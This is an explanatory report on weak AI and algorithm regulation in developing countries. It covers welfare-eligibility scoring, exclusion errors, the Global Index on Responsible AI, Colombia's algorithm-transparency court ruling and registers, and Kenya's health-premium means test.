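# Gaps in AI regulation in the Global South and the algorithmic abuse of vulnerable people

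## What the regulatory gap is and how large it is

Governments and companies in developing countries use automated systems to decide who receives food or cash aid, whom the police stop, who gets a loan and which children social workers visit. Some of these systems are machine-learning models, while others are simple formulas or programs that compare databases. The regulatory gap is the lack of effective legal protection for people against these systems. A country may have no rule, a non-binding rule, a binding rule that nobody enforces, or a rule that does not apply to the foreign company behind the system.

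Amos Toh, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, said in a Texas Public Radio interview (2023) that the number of countries using algorithms of this sort to distribute cash assistance had risen from 23 to 60, by the World Bank's count. New systems are still appearing. Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026) describes a "Family Score", based on existing government records, that an Indian engineering institute has demonstrated with the state of Andhra Pradesh.

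### A refused grant in Soweto

The Star's *How is South Africa's welfare algorithm failing the poor?* (2025) describes the case of Mtshali, who sells tomatoes in the South African township of Soweto. She applied online for the Social Relief of Distress grant, a state payment to people with almost no income, and the system rejected her more than half a dozen times with an automated message that it had identified a source of income. The test scans applicants' bank accounts against a poverty line of 624 rand (about US$35). Mtshali thinks it counted money that relatives occasionally lent her, which does not qualify as monthly income, but some rejections came when she had no extra money in the account. According to the article, 10 million eligible South Africans go without welfare payments, though that figure covers all administrative obstacles, including the bank check.

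The state uses money arriving in a bank account as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for whether a person has an income. If Mtshali is entitled to the grant, the refusal of her application counts towards the exclusion error, which is the share of entitled people the system leaves out. The inclusion error is the share of selected people who are not entitled.

Inclusion and exclusion errors can differ widely. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 families in a district are entitled to a grant, and that a scoring system selects 100 families, of whom 80 are entitled. The inclusion error is 20 in 100, or 20%. But 120 of the 200 entitled families receive nothing, so the exclusion error is 60%. An official could truthfully announce that four in five payments reach the right people, but the announcement would leave out most of the harm. Engineers who test face recognition or fraud detection express the same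 results as success rates instead of error rates. The detection rate is the share of true cases that a system flags at the threshold in use (here 40%), and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true (here 80%).

A published error figure may be neither of these. *Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget* (Khalisha, 2026) reported that Indonesia's statistics agency acknowledged a 23% error rate in the model that estimates household spending for the national registry. This is not the share of poor households that lose their aid, because the effect of an error depends on how close a household is to the cut-off. A family far below it still qualifies when the estimate is some way off, but a small error can cost a family near the line all its aid.

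The error was only part of Mtshali's trouble. She also lacked effective redress, meaning a way to have an automated decision explained, reviewed and corrected. She could apply again, and did, but she got the same kind of answer each time.

### How the harm arises

Algorithmic abuse is harm done to people through an automated system, whether or not anyone intends it. In deliberate misuse, the system works as its operator wants but the purpose is wrong, as when police track protesters by their faces. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found credible evidence that governments in 35 of 135 countries had deployed AI systems posing an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democratic government. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance, which identifies people in bulk by their faces or other bodily features. Making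 these systems more accurate does not prevent this kind of abuse and may well make it worse.

Designers can build a discriminatory system without ill will. If they choose a proxy or training data that fits one group worse than another, the system makes more mistakes about that group. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, written by Sequera Buzarquis for the Paraguayan digital rights organisation TEDIC, gives the example of face recognition, which has higher error rates for Black women. A single figure for overall accuracy does not show this difference.

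All systems make mistakes, and a mistake becomes abuse when the operator has no working way to find and reverse it. Indonesia removed 1.9 million recipients from its cash transfers. Devpolicy's *Who gets help and why* reports that protests followed, especially from people who felt they had lost their place because of system errors or unfounded accusations. Some of them may have been wrong, but only a review of each case could establish that, and mass removal is dangerous without one.

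A regulator has to know which of these harms it is facing, because the remedies differ. If a system's purpose is illegitimate, the sensible rule is a ban. Discriminatory design has to be detected, through either an impact assessment or an audit. An impact assessment is a written study, usually made before a system is used, of whom it may harm and how its operator will prevent that. An audit is an independent examination of a particular system's data, behaviour or effects, with documented findings. Uncorrected error calls above all for redress. One system can do harm in all these ways at once, and a face recognition network that police use against protesters will also misidentify some of them.

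### Who is exposed

Vulnerable people, in this context, are those more exposed to a system's errors or less able to contest them. Refugees, Indigenous people, children and informal workers are often vulnerable in this sense, usually because of their circumstances, which a regulator can look for directly.

A person without an identity document may never be added to the registry that the system uses, and has little evidence to prove an entry wrong. Missing data does similar harm less visibly. A street trader has no payslip, so the system must estimate her income from proxies, and a score based on government records has little data behind it where those records are sparse. An online application form may also exclude people before any algorithm runs. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that put internet use at 94%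 of people in high-income countries and 23% in low-income countries.

Mistakes do more harm when people depend on one provider. A borrower refused by one lender can try another, but nobody can apply to a second state for the same grant, and a refugee in a camp may have only one source of food. Someone with less than 624 rand also cannot afford a lawyer. Sequera Buzarquis writes that language models are virtually nonexistent for more than 400 Indigenous languages in Latin America, which affects access to public services as those services come to rely on them. She adds that Indigenous peoples, migrants and people in poverty often face significant barriers to reaching regulators through formal channels. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system works well.

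### Four ways for the law to be missing

A country has no rule if neither an AI law nor an older law on data, equality or administration covers the system. More often, the government has issued soft law, meaning a strategy, guideline or charter that states aims but creates no enforceable duty. A government can use soft law to prepare for legislation and to tell civil servants what their minister expects, but Mtshali could not rely on it in court. For that she needs a binding rule, which is a law, decree or regulation that creates enforceable duties.

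The word "someone" is important in that definition. In many countries the obvious candidate is the data protection authority, the public body that enforces the law on personal data. If the government never appoints the authority's members, or gives it no budget for inspections, the country has gone from having only soft law to having a law that nobody enforces, and the applicant at the counter is no better protected.

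Even a well-staffed regulator may lack power over a foreign supplier. The company that built the model may have no office in the country and may keep the software, data and test results abroad. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, count about 260 data centres in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. Danish warns that developing countries risk a dependent role in the AI economy, supplying data and cheap labour while the returns go elsewhere. A ministry in that position can threaten to stop buying, but it may have no other system to use.

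### What "Global South" covers

In UN-based statistics, the Global South means the economies that the UN classifies as developing. The Global Index uses this definition, which is workable for counting but puts South Sudan, China and Singapore into one group.

People in politics often use the term "Global South" to mean something other than a group of countries with similar incomes. The South Centre, the intergovernmental organisation that published Danish's paper, exists to promote the unity of developing countries in negotiations while recognising their different interests. A common name is useful for that purpose even if the countries' incomes differ. Sequera Buzarquis reports that speakers at civil society meetings around the 2026 AI summit in India used the term constantly, but described it as "a position rather than a place", a category that outsiders had imposed on very different countries.

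Cai and Guan try to replace the single label "Global South" with four types of state, based on capability (infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulators) and the main goal of AI policy. Most African Union members, such as Kenya, Ghana and Senegal, are "development-first". They have low to medium capability and treat AI as a tool for farming, health and schooling. South-East Asian states such as Indonesia and Malaysia are "rule-balancing" and work through flexible regional guidelines. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are "sovereignty-shaping" because they have the markets or the money to promote their own rules. Pacific island and Caribbean states are mostly "external-embedding". They take their templates from the EU, UNESCO or a regional body because they lack both an AI industry and the staff to write rules from scratch.

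The typology is imperfect. Cai and Guan concede that Singapore does not fit the usual idea of the South, that the Gulf states are better described as capital-driven hubs, and that South Africa, Brazil and Indonesia may change type depending on the issue. They also treat China as one of three outside powers whose rules put pressure on the South, although the UN classifies it as part of the South. The types still help in judging which advice suits a country. Advice to draft a comprehensive law and staff an agency to enforce it may suit Brazil, but in Fiji it could produce a copied statute and no one to apply it.

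### Measuring the gap

The broadest measurement so far is the Global Index on Responsible AI. For its second edition, country researchers collected 68,138 data points on 135 countries and jurisdictions, using public evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. They recorded 376 frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines) and looked separately for signs that governments were carrying them out.

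Adams and colleagues turn this material into a score from 0 to 100. They divide the field into five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour, safety, and the state's own use of AI. Within each dimension, AI policy counts for 60%, the activity of civil society organisations for 10%, and "enabling conditions" for 30%, which are general features of a country such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and access to public information. If a government has documented unacceptable uses of AI, they multiply its score by a factor that ranges from 0.96 for one category of misuse to 0.90 for four or more.

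The index weights AI policy at 60%, civil society at 10% and enabling conditions at 30%. South Africa scores 10.8, 43.7 and 62.7 on these, for a total of about 29.7. Nearly two thirds of that total comes from enabling conditions and would remain if the government had no AI policy. Tunisia scores 16.4 overall with zero for AI policy. Part of the difference between rich and poor countries in the index therefore reflects wealth and institutions in general.

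The global average score is about 35. Countries in the Global North average 55 and those in the Global South average 27. Southern scores range from 4.0 in South Sudan to 63.3 in Brazil, just above Spain's. Of the 135 governments, 128 show some commitment to responsible AI. But 31 countries have adopted no framework on any of the index's 17 policy topics, so at least 24 of the 128 commitments consist of something less, such as a training programme or a working group.

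When Southern countries' frameworks cover a topic, they are non-binding in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in the North. These percentages understate the difference because Southern countries also cover fewer topics, an average of 4.7 compared with 11.1 in the North. Multiplying the average number of topics by the share that is binding gives roughly one topic with binding rules in a typical Southern country and six in a Northern one. Figures from Adams and colleagues also show that the gap differs by region.

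| Region | Topics with binding rules | Topics with soft law only | Topics with no framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4.7% | 15.8% | 79.5% |
| Caribbean | 2.2% | 10.3% | 87.5% |
| Middle East | 2.9% | 45.9% | 51.2% |
| Asia and Oceania | 8.2% | 32.4% | 59.4% |
| South and Central America | 14.7% | 29.0% | 56.3% |
| Europe | 45.8% | 25.6% | 28.7% |
| Northern America | 55.9% | 26.5% | 17.6% |

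Most countries in Africa and the Caribbean have no framework for regulating AI. Middle Eastern governments have written a great deal on the subject, but almost none of it is binding.

The gap between Northern and Southern countries has grown from 5.7 topics to 6.4 since the first edition, published in 2024. Southern countries increased the number of topics they cover by 83%, from 2.5 to 4.7, while Northern countries increased theirs by 35%, from 8.2 to 11.1, but the North added more topics. Gains in enforceability were even more uneven. Of the 76 gains between the editions, 67 were in the North, and the EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of those, across 21 member states. Without that law, the North would have 16 gains and the South 9, in a sample of 37 Northern and 98 Southern countries. Progress outside Europe has been slow almost everywhere.

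The index records evidence of implementation for 45% of framework cases in the Global South and 66% in the Global North. Even a workshop for officials counts as implementation, and training courses and workshops are among the most common activities recorded. The share of rules that an authority would enforce against a ministry or a company must be smaller, but the index does not give a figure for it.

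Two forewords to the index differ on the cause. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, regards many of these shortfalls as development gaps, because governments lack money, infrastructure and people who can evaluate a system. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, rejects lack of capacity as the explanation for soft law. He cites Peru, which has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the South, as evidence that legal skill is not missing. He thinks these states lack bargaining power, because they must regulate technologies that they depend on and cannot yet replace. Opp also mentions bargaining power, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Dhar's account seems to explain better why governments choose soft law, while lack of staff and money more plausibly explains why frameworks, binding or not, go unused. If that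 is right, training regulators will do little to move governments away from soft law, and joint negotiation with suppliers will do little to get existing frameworks used.

### What the index leaves out

The index measures published governance, not what happens to people. Adams and colleagues did not examine individual AI systems or the conduct of companies, so the scores do not directly measure whether a country can apply its rules to a foreign supplier. Nigeria, at 45.9, scores above both Singapore and India, which is believable for published documents but much less so for the capacity to inspect a model. South Africa is not among the 35 countries with recorded misuse, and Mtshali's refusals do not lower its score.

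The penalty for misuse is also biased, because researchers can record only what journalists, courts or activists have exposed. The Netherlands has the highest average across the five dimensions, 77.2, but falls to fifth place with 69.5 because it receives the penalty for four categories of misuse. Myanmar receives the penalty for one category and Turkmenistan receives none. About four in ten Northern governments and one in five Southern ones appear on the list of 35, but this does not show that Southern governments behave better. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also accept that a government responsible for serious violations may still score relatively well, because the penalty depends on the number of categories and never removes more than a tenth of the score.

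The sample depended on where the project could find suitable researchers. Its evidence stops at 30 September 2025, more than a year before December 2026, and the scores omit any law adopted between those dates. Anyone relying on a low score for a particular country therefore also needs to check its current laws. The next edition will cover the period up to September 2027.

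## Finding out which systems are in use

A regulator needs to know which ministries use automated systems and for what, and a country's index score is little help with that. The regulator has to list these systems first. A government cannot test or switch off a system it does not know it has, and a person cannot contest an automated decision if she believes a clerk made it. Mtshali at least received a message about her income, but an applicant whose name never appears on the list of beneficiaries may not suspect that a computer was involved.

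Governments seldom have to publish a list of the algorithmic systems they use. Adams and colleagues found that fewer than one in five of the countries in their index require the state to disclose them. Elsewhere, someone has to search for these systems, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest source of information.

### Where to look

The president's office or the finance ministry can send a circular asking every public body to report its systems by a fixed date and name a contact person. This costs almost nothing. In Chile, Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms* reports, more than 800 public bodies were surveyed by GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, and the Council for Transparency, which oversees access to public information. Their joint study, GobLab UAI and Consejo para la Transparencia's *Transparencia algorítmica en el sector público*, covered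 programs that follow fixed steps as well as AI. The broader scope matters because an official asked only about "AI" can truthfully answer no even if the agency uses a formula to rank applicants. A better question is whether the agency uses any software, formula or spreadsheet to score, rank, match or flag people.

Procurement records can be used to check the replies. In his foreword to the index, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme writes that governments rarely adopt AI through one visible decision, and more often do so piecemeal, through purchases, vendor platforms and office software. A contract for a scoring system may therefore have a title like "registry modernisation", so searching for functions ("verification", "biometric", "eligibility") or known suppliers will probably find more than searching for "artificial intelligence". If a ministry has renewed a contract, it is probably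 still using the system. Procurement records do not show systems that staff built themselves or that a company lent free of charge.

Loan and grant documents can help fill those gaps and identify systems that donors paid for. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) estimates that dedicated funding for AI in development comes to US$350–600 million a year and that roughly a dozen institutions provide most of it, few enough for one person to search their project pages. However, these documents record plans, and a planned system may never have gone into use. Funders can also get access that others can't. The paper describes a child-welfare system in Latin America, covering 3.9 million children, whose funder prompted an audit with broad access to the data. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, so the funder learned far more than the public did.

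Freedom of information laws in principle oblige the body named in a request to answer. Hermosilla (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*, reports that in 2019 requests about seven automated systems in Chile produced one complete answer. In September 2025, the Council for Transparency sent requests to 18 bodies that it thought might use such systems for benefits or services. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026), ten acknowledged having them, including those behind the household registry, the universal pension and school admissions. Five bodies left out some of the requested information, and one replied after the legal deadline. This is a better result than in 2019, though an ordinary applicant may get less cooperation than the Council, which supervises the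 law.

Journalism, lawsuits and complaints are slow and find cases haphazardly, but they can expose a use that no ministry would report. The city of Buenos Aires could lawfully use its face recognition system only to look for listed fugitives. As Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount, technical examinations that a court ordered in 2022 revealed searches for over 15,000 other people. A register entry that accurately stated the system's official purpose would not have shown this. If hundreds of people complain of identically worded refusals received in the same week, a program probably wrote them.

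### What the searches have found

Latin America has by far the best inventory in the Global South, but even there the totals depend on who counted. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing in summer 2026, still use a 2024 count of 234 public-sector algorithms. There is little public information on which institutions own these systems, whether they still operate or how well they perform, and the researchers who compiled the list could not find out.

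A larger inventory at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá has since filled part of that gap. In *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados*, Gutiérrez (2026) reports the status of 929 AI systems in Latin America and the Caribbean: 721 are operating, 79 are in pilots, 53 were pilots that were never expanded, 26 have been suspended and 50 have been discontinued. Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos (2025), the university project that maintains the inventory, put the total above 1,000 systems in 27 countries on its first anniversary, in March 2026. The rise from 234 does not show how fast the number of systems has grown, because different teams searched with different methods.

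Of the 721 systems in operation, 163 are in public security and 131 in justice, together about 41%. Only 22 are in "social inclusion". That figure understates Latin American welfare offices' use of automation, because the inventory covers AI and many benefits systems are formulas or database checks. The same project's separate list of automated decision systems, which also includes simpler programs, has more than 400 entries for Colombia alone. An earlier mapping, summarised in Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos' *Publicaciones académicas*, found 113 in 2023.

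Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no comparable overview for any other region of the Global South, so a regulator in most of Africa and Asia will start with the circular.

### The CoronApp case

Colombia's disclosure rules exist because one man asked for the source code of a government app and contested the refusal. Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), the Constitutional Court's judgment of 26 February 2025, describes the history. On 6 August 2020, Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked the National Digital Agency for the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app, and the record of all its versions. Source code is the instructions that programmers write, and it is separate from the data that users enter. The app held data on about 13 million people.

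The agency refused in October. It argued that the code could expose users' personal information and that the app was not a finished product because it was still changing. When Upegui appealed, the agency added that the National Institute of Health owned the copyright. He then filed a *tutela*, a complaint for breach of a fundamental right. Two courts rejected it in early 2021, largely because they were unsure of the technical risk and preferred caution.

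The Constitutional Court reversed the lower courts' rulings. Under Colombia's 2014 transparency law, a body that withholds information must prove that disclosure would cause present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The agencies had described attacks by unidentified people at an unspecified time. The judges reasoned that criminals could build a fake version of the app without the code, and that any weakness in the database would come from poor security, which the agencies had a duty to fix anyway. The agencies also could not wait for a final version, since software in use never has one. The lower courts had resolved doubts in favour of secrecy, although the law favours disclosure in such cases.

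More broadly, the Court held that algorithmic transparency is part of the constitutional right of access to public information. It covers both answering requests (passive transparency) and publishing information without being asked (active transparency). The Court did not recognize a right to all government code. If full publication would endanger national security or reveal business secrets, a public body may remove the risky passages, allow a third party to audit the system, or give a meaningful explanation of how it works.

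The judges gave the health ministry, which by then owned the app, 15 working days to hand over the code and its history, and told it to secure users' data first. They gave the National Digital Agency, the Procuraduría (the inspector-general's office) and the Defensoría (the ombudsman) six months to issue minimum standards for all state algorithms. They also told the three health and digital bodies to apply the judgment to future requests, and told the judiciary's training school to teach judges about algorithmic transparency.

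The Procuraduría, which had argued before the Court that the refusal was lawful, complied with the order on standards by issuing them jointly with the Defensoría on 30 September 2025. This was seven months after the judgment, but the six-month deadline ran from its notification. It remains unclear whether Upegui received the code. By the time he won, four and a half years after his request, the ministry had renamed the app and then retired it. A right to request information is therefore a poor substitute for a duty to publish it, at least for people who need it while a system is running.

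### Colombia, Chile and Brazil

The Colombian standards, Procuraduría General de la Nación and Defensoría del Pueblo's *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025), apply to public bodies at every level and to private organisations that perform public functions. They cover AI, automated decision systems, and apps that collect personal data for tracking people or monitoring risks. Each body must publish nine items about each system on its website:

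- its name, its objective and the official function it serves
- its status, whether it uses personal data and what types of data it processes
- who developed it, where to send objections and where to ask for information

A body must publish more about systems that allocate benefits, predict crime or fraud, profile people, or support services for children, migrants and other vulnerable groups. For these systems, it must also publish the decision criteria, the reasons for automating, the main findings of an impact assessment made before launch, the measures against risk, the objection procedure and the origin of any training data. All bodies must complete an annual survey between 5 September and 5 February, and the authorities must publish the combined results in early March, starting in 2026.

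A directive binds officials but is weaker than a statute. The Colombian digital rights foundation Karisma (2025) judged the draft complete and responsive to the Court's order, but acknowledged that a directive has limits.

Chile began earlier than Colombia but asks less of public bodies. GobLab has kept a public repository since 2021, but the state has no register of its own and no law requires bodies to publish details of their algorithms. *Informe nacional de Chile* reports 92 systems in 54 institutions in 2021 and 117 systems in 2024. The Council for Transparency recommends that each body publish these details in a special section of its website. Índice Latam calls this the region's first regulation on the matter, although it is only a recommendation. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Algoritmos en el Estado* (2025) presents it as a step towards a possible register and a central portal. The Council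 does want bodies to state what a system cost and whether anyone has audited it, which Colombia's nine basic items do not cover.

In Brazil, the clearest duty to report AI use falls on the courts, which since 2020 have had to report their AI projects to the National Council of Justice, the judiciary's administrative body. This duty does not cover welfare offices or the police. The government did release the code of its Covid-19 app, as Karisma pointed out to the Colombian judges. Money for wider oversight seems scarce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put Brazil's national AI plan at about US$4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% of that, or under US$22 million, for oversight and governance.

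Colombia's seems the best of these models for a country to start with. A small administration could apply it first to benefits, policing and child protection and leave office chatbots for later.

### Designing the register

How a government defines a system largely determines which systems it finds. Colombia counts any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, including rule-based programs. This is a sound test because it depends on what a system does to people, and officials don't have to decide what counts as AI.

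Gutiérrez found 83 public registers worldwide, 75 of them active. Their ten most common fields are the system's name, what it does, the unit responsible, the technical method, status, data sources, whether it was developed in-house or externally, a contact, the use of personal data, and source code. Cost, purchasing, audits, results and effects on people are mostly missing. A journalist or an ombudsman would need that information, and a refused applicant needs to know where to object. The sample below, for an invented benefits system, omits the source code field to make room for these details.

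| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Name and status | Household Support Score, version 3; in use since July 2024 |
| Responsible unit | Benefits Directorate, Ministry of Social Affairs |
| Decision it affects | Which households receive the monthly food grant; district officers may overrule the score |
| Method | Fixed formula with 14 items, including roof material and electricity use; no machine learning |
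| Data | Personal data from the 2022 household survey, civil registry and electricity company |
| People affected | 400,000 applicant households a year; weak data on refugees and people without papers |
| Developer and cost | Foreign contractor; US$600,000 from a development loan, then US$90,000 a year |
| Last test | March 2026, 2,000 households: 280 of 800 entitled households left out (exclusion error 35%); 130 of 650 selected households not entitled (inclusion error 20%) |
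| Impact assessment | May 2024; summary on ministry website |
| Objections | Any district office, in person or by phone, within 60 days; reply within 15 working days |
| Last checked | 1 November 2026, by the head of the Benefits Directorate |

If nobody has tested the system, the entry should read "never tested". A ministry should be able to fill in the other fields in an afternoon. If it cannot, the regulator has learned that nobody properly controls the system.

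The body that uses the system should be responsible for filing, even where a contractor runs it, and a named official should sign. Aid agencies need separate attention because a register that binds only public bodies may omit the system used to decide who gets food in a refugee camp. Publishing the names of bodies that miss the deadline is inexpensive but easy to ignore. Withholding money probably works better. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite rules on public access to research, where compliance passed 80% once funders tied enforcement to grant payments. A finance ministry could refuse to renew the contract of an unregistered system, although for a food programme it should set a grace period so that claimants do not suffer for the ministry's delay.

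### How registers fail

When filing is voluntary, some bodies that use systems don't report them, and a regulator can measure how many. Of the ten Chilean bodies that admitted to having systems in 2025, six had no section about them on their websites. The Council also examined ten other bodies with the section, and seven declared that they had no systems. Those declarations may well be true, but the findings suggest that bodies with nothing to disclose find it easiest to comply. The remedy is to send information requests to a sample of bodies each year and compare the answers with the register.

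Entries also become outdated. Warning signs include a "pilot" that is three years old, a contact who has left, or the same date on all of a ministry's entries. In the Andes inventory, 129 of the 929 systems had been suspended or discontinued, or were pilots that never expanded, so a list that nobody rechecks will soon contain many systems that are no longer in use. Colombia requires yearly updates, prompt notice of significant changes, and an explanation within three months when a body stops using a system.

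Under security exemptions, police and border agencies report nothing about their systems. Public security is the largest field in the Andes inventory, so a national register that lists no police systems is hardly credible. Agencies can legitimately keep some details secret, such as the threshold that triggers a fraud alert, but they rarely need to hide a system's existence, purpose or legal basis. Colombia's Constitutional Court had already struck down a blanket exclusion for defence and security documents in 2013, and the directive requires a body that wants to withhold information to prove that disclosure would cause harm.

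A spreadsheet that nobody counts as AI is harder to spot, because the official who leaves it out of the register may be acting in good faith. Even Colombia's broad definition excludes systems for administrative management, transactions and payments, and a ministry could easily describe a benefits database in those terms. A regulator can catch the omission by starting from the decisions a ministry makes instead of the technology it uses. If a grant programme has 400,000 applicants, a cut-off score and no entry in the register, the regulator should ask the ministry how it calculates the score.

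## Checking systems that decide who receives benefits

Most ministries score applicants by predicting how poor each household is from things officials can observe, such as its roof or electricity use. Others search government databases for a reason to disqualify the applicant, and many do both. A reviewer has to find out how many entitled families the system leaves out, who they are, and what happens when one of them objects.

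### From a questionnaire to a cut-off

Economists call the predictive method a proxy means test. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, traces it to the work of Margaret Grosh at the World Bank in the mid-1990s, for countries where few households have payslips or tax records. It has four steps:

1. Statisticians survey a sample of households and add up what each one consumes. They prefer consumption to income because people report their spending more accurately.
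2. They fit a formula, usually a linear regression, that predicts consumption from proxies such as the number of rooms, schooling or ownership of a radio. Each proxy receives a weight.
3. The ministry collects the same proxies from every applicant, by questionnaire or from linked databases, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It ranks the applicants and selects those below a cut-off, which may be a poverty line or simply the point where the money runs out.

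All 60 countries in the World Bank's count keep a social registry, a database that stores such answers for several programmes. Registries go out of date. If officials survey a family in 2010 and never return, a programme that uses the registry in 2015 will rely on five-year-old information. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) explains that the Bank's remedy is a "dynamic" registry, which takes updates from other government databases. This keeps the data fresher but also brings in the errors in those databases.

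### What an error rate means in families

Suppose the poorest 200,000 of a country's 1,000,000 households are entitled to a grant, and the ministry selects 200,000 households. Each entitled household it misses leaves a place for one that is not entitled, so the exclusion and inclusion errors are equal. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for the Australian aid agency that found exclusion errors of 44% to 71% in four countries.

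| Method | Exclusion and inclusion error | Entitled families selected | Entitled families left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 0% | 200,000 | 0 |
| Proxy means test, best rate in the study | 44% | 112,000 | 88,000 |
| Proxy means test, worst rate in the study | 71% | 58,000 | 142,000 |
| Lottery | 80% | 40,000 | 160,000 |

The worst rate is pessimistic for this example because errors grow as the target group gets smaller, and the highest rates came from tests aimed at groups smaller than the poorest fifth. At the best rate, the test reaches nearly three times as many entitled families as a lottery but misses 88,000. The table also assumes every household applies.

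A shortage of money also excludes people. If 200,000 families are entitled to a grant and the ministry can pay for only 100,000, even a perfect ranking leaves out half of them, an exclusion error of 50% with no inclusion error. A reviewer should ask for separate figures on exclusion caused by the budget and exclusion caused by ranking errors, because a better formula can reduce only the latter.

Proxy means tests also tend to overestimate the consumption of poor households and underestimate that of rich ones, because a regression pulls its predictions towards the average. The pull is stronger when R², the share of the variation in consumption that the formula explains, is lower. These models normally work on a logarithmic scale, where a household's predicted distance from the average is typically R² times its true distance. Lighthouse Reports reconstructed Kenya's model and found an R² of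 0.46 for rural households and 0.66 for urban ones. If a rural family consumes half as much as a typical one, the model would on average put its consumption at about 73% of the typical level (0.5 to the power of 0.46), which is 45% too high. In towns, the prediction would be about 27% too high.

If a programme only ranks households, a uniform pull of predicted incomes towards the average does little damage, because it leaves the order unchanged. Errors in the ranking come from the scatter of individual predictions. But if a programme charges people according to their predicted income, the same pull makes poorer people pay too much and richer people too little.

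### Charging the poor for a wrong prediction

Kenya's Social Health Authority replaced the old national health insurance fund in October 2024. Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) sets out its contribution rates. Employers deduct 2.75% of gross pay from salaried workers. Households without a salary pay 2.75% of the income that the authority estimates for them. Both groups pay at least 300 shillings (about US$2.3) a month.

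The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) reports that Peris Nduta, a mother of four who washes other people's clothes in Nairobi, broke her leg and learned at the hospital that she owed 7,800 shillings, a year's premiums at 650 a month. At 2.75% of income, that premium implies earnings of about 23,600 shillings a month. The friends who had carried her there raised less than half the money, and the hospital sent her home for a week before it operated.

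The reporters behind her story wanted to know how common such errors were. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) was a joint investigation with the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. In August 2025, the reporters asked the authority for the formula. It did not reply, so they complained to the ombudsman, who ordered it to respond. In November, the authority disclosed the 43 variables and the type of regression but withheld the weights. The reporters therefore obtained the 2021 household survey the authority had used to build its model, fitted the regressions to 80% of the households and tested them on the rest.

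The model overestimated 80% of the poorest households, got 16% right, and underestimated more than 60% of the richest. Among the poorest 40% of households, the exclusion error was 39%, compared with 60% under a lottery. Among the poorest quarter, it was over half. Poor families who did not look poor, such as those with electricity, a secondary education or a home in a richer county, fared worst. In Murang'a county, an elderly couple who sometimes skipped meals would pay more than 2.5 times the correct premium, partly because they owned a radio and had a covered toilet. Lighthouse Reports warns that the authority may clean or adjust its data in ways the reconstruction does not reproduce, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the direction of the error is much less so because any regression of this sort produces it.

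The people who designed the test knew this. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on an early version, told the reporters that the designers could avoid either overestimates for poor households or underestimates for rich ones, and that the government chose to prioritise accuracy for the rich. He reasoned that a rich person who pays too little will never come forward, whereas a poor person who pays too much can appeal. That is fair if appeals are quick and easy, but someone who needs an operation this week cannot wait for one. IDinsight, a consultancy that reviewed the system before the launch, called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and recommended giving people a way to contest their premiums. It also proposed a redesigned model, but in Lighthouse Reports' tests that model put 47% of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the original.

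The authority defends the system by pointing to the old fees. In its example, reported in People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after expose*, an informal worker earning 10,000 shillings a month used to pay 500, or 5%, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17%. If the model assesses the poorer worker correctly, she would now pay the minimum of 300, or 3%, which is an improvement. If it puts her at the same level as Nduta, she would pay 6.5%. Even the minimum is heavy for the very poor, since a person living alone on the rural poverty line of 3,947 shillings would pay 7.6% of it.

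The authority also replied that it assesses 92% of informal households at 850 shillings or less, according to Citizen Digital's *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*. This figure does not show whether the assessments are right. An official had earlier said that a new algorithm would raise the average informal premium from 560 to 880 shillings, The Star's *SHA to snoop on mobile money, KRA records* (2025) reported. At that time, about 1.5 million people whom the authority classed as destitute paid nothing.

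Few informal members seem to be paying. By the end of March 2026 the authority had 16.8 million principal members, 12.6 million of them informal, and 4.78 million active contributors. If all 4.2 million salaried members were contributing, only about 5% of the informal members were. Unaffordable premiums are one likely reason, though some healthy people may put off paying until they fall ill. In July 2026 President Ruto announced that Kenya would abandon a similar means test for university funding. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that a senator asked him to apply the same reasoning to health. The health test was still in use in late November.

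### Rules around the formula

A formula with a low error rate can still be part of a programme whose other rules exclude people, as in Jordan's Takaful cash transfer. The National Aid Fund, which runs it, first uses records from 37 government agencies to check whether a household meets the basic conditions. It then uses 57 indicators to rank those that pass, and enrols the poorest first until the places run out. In the first half of 2022 more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so at least 280,000 would have been turned away whatever formula the fund used. The fund told them they were "not among the poorest".

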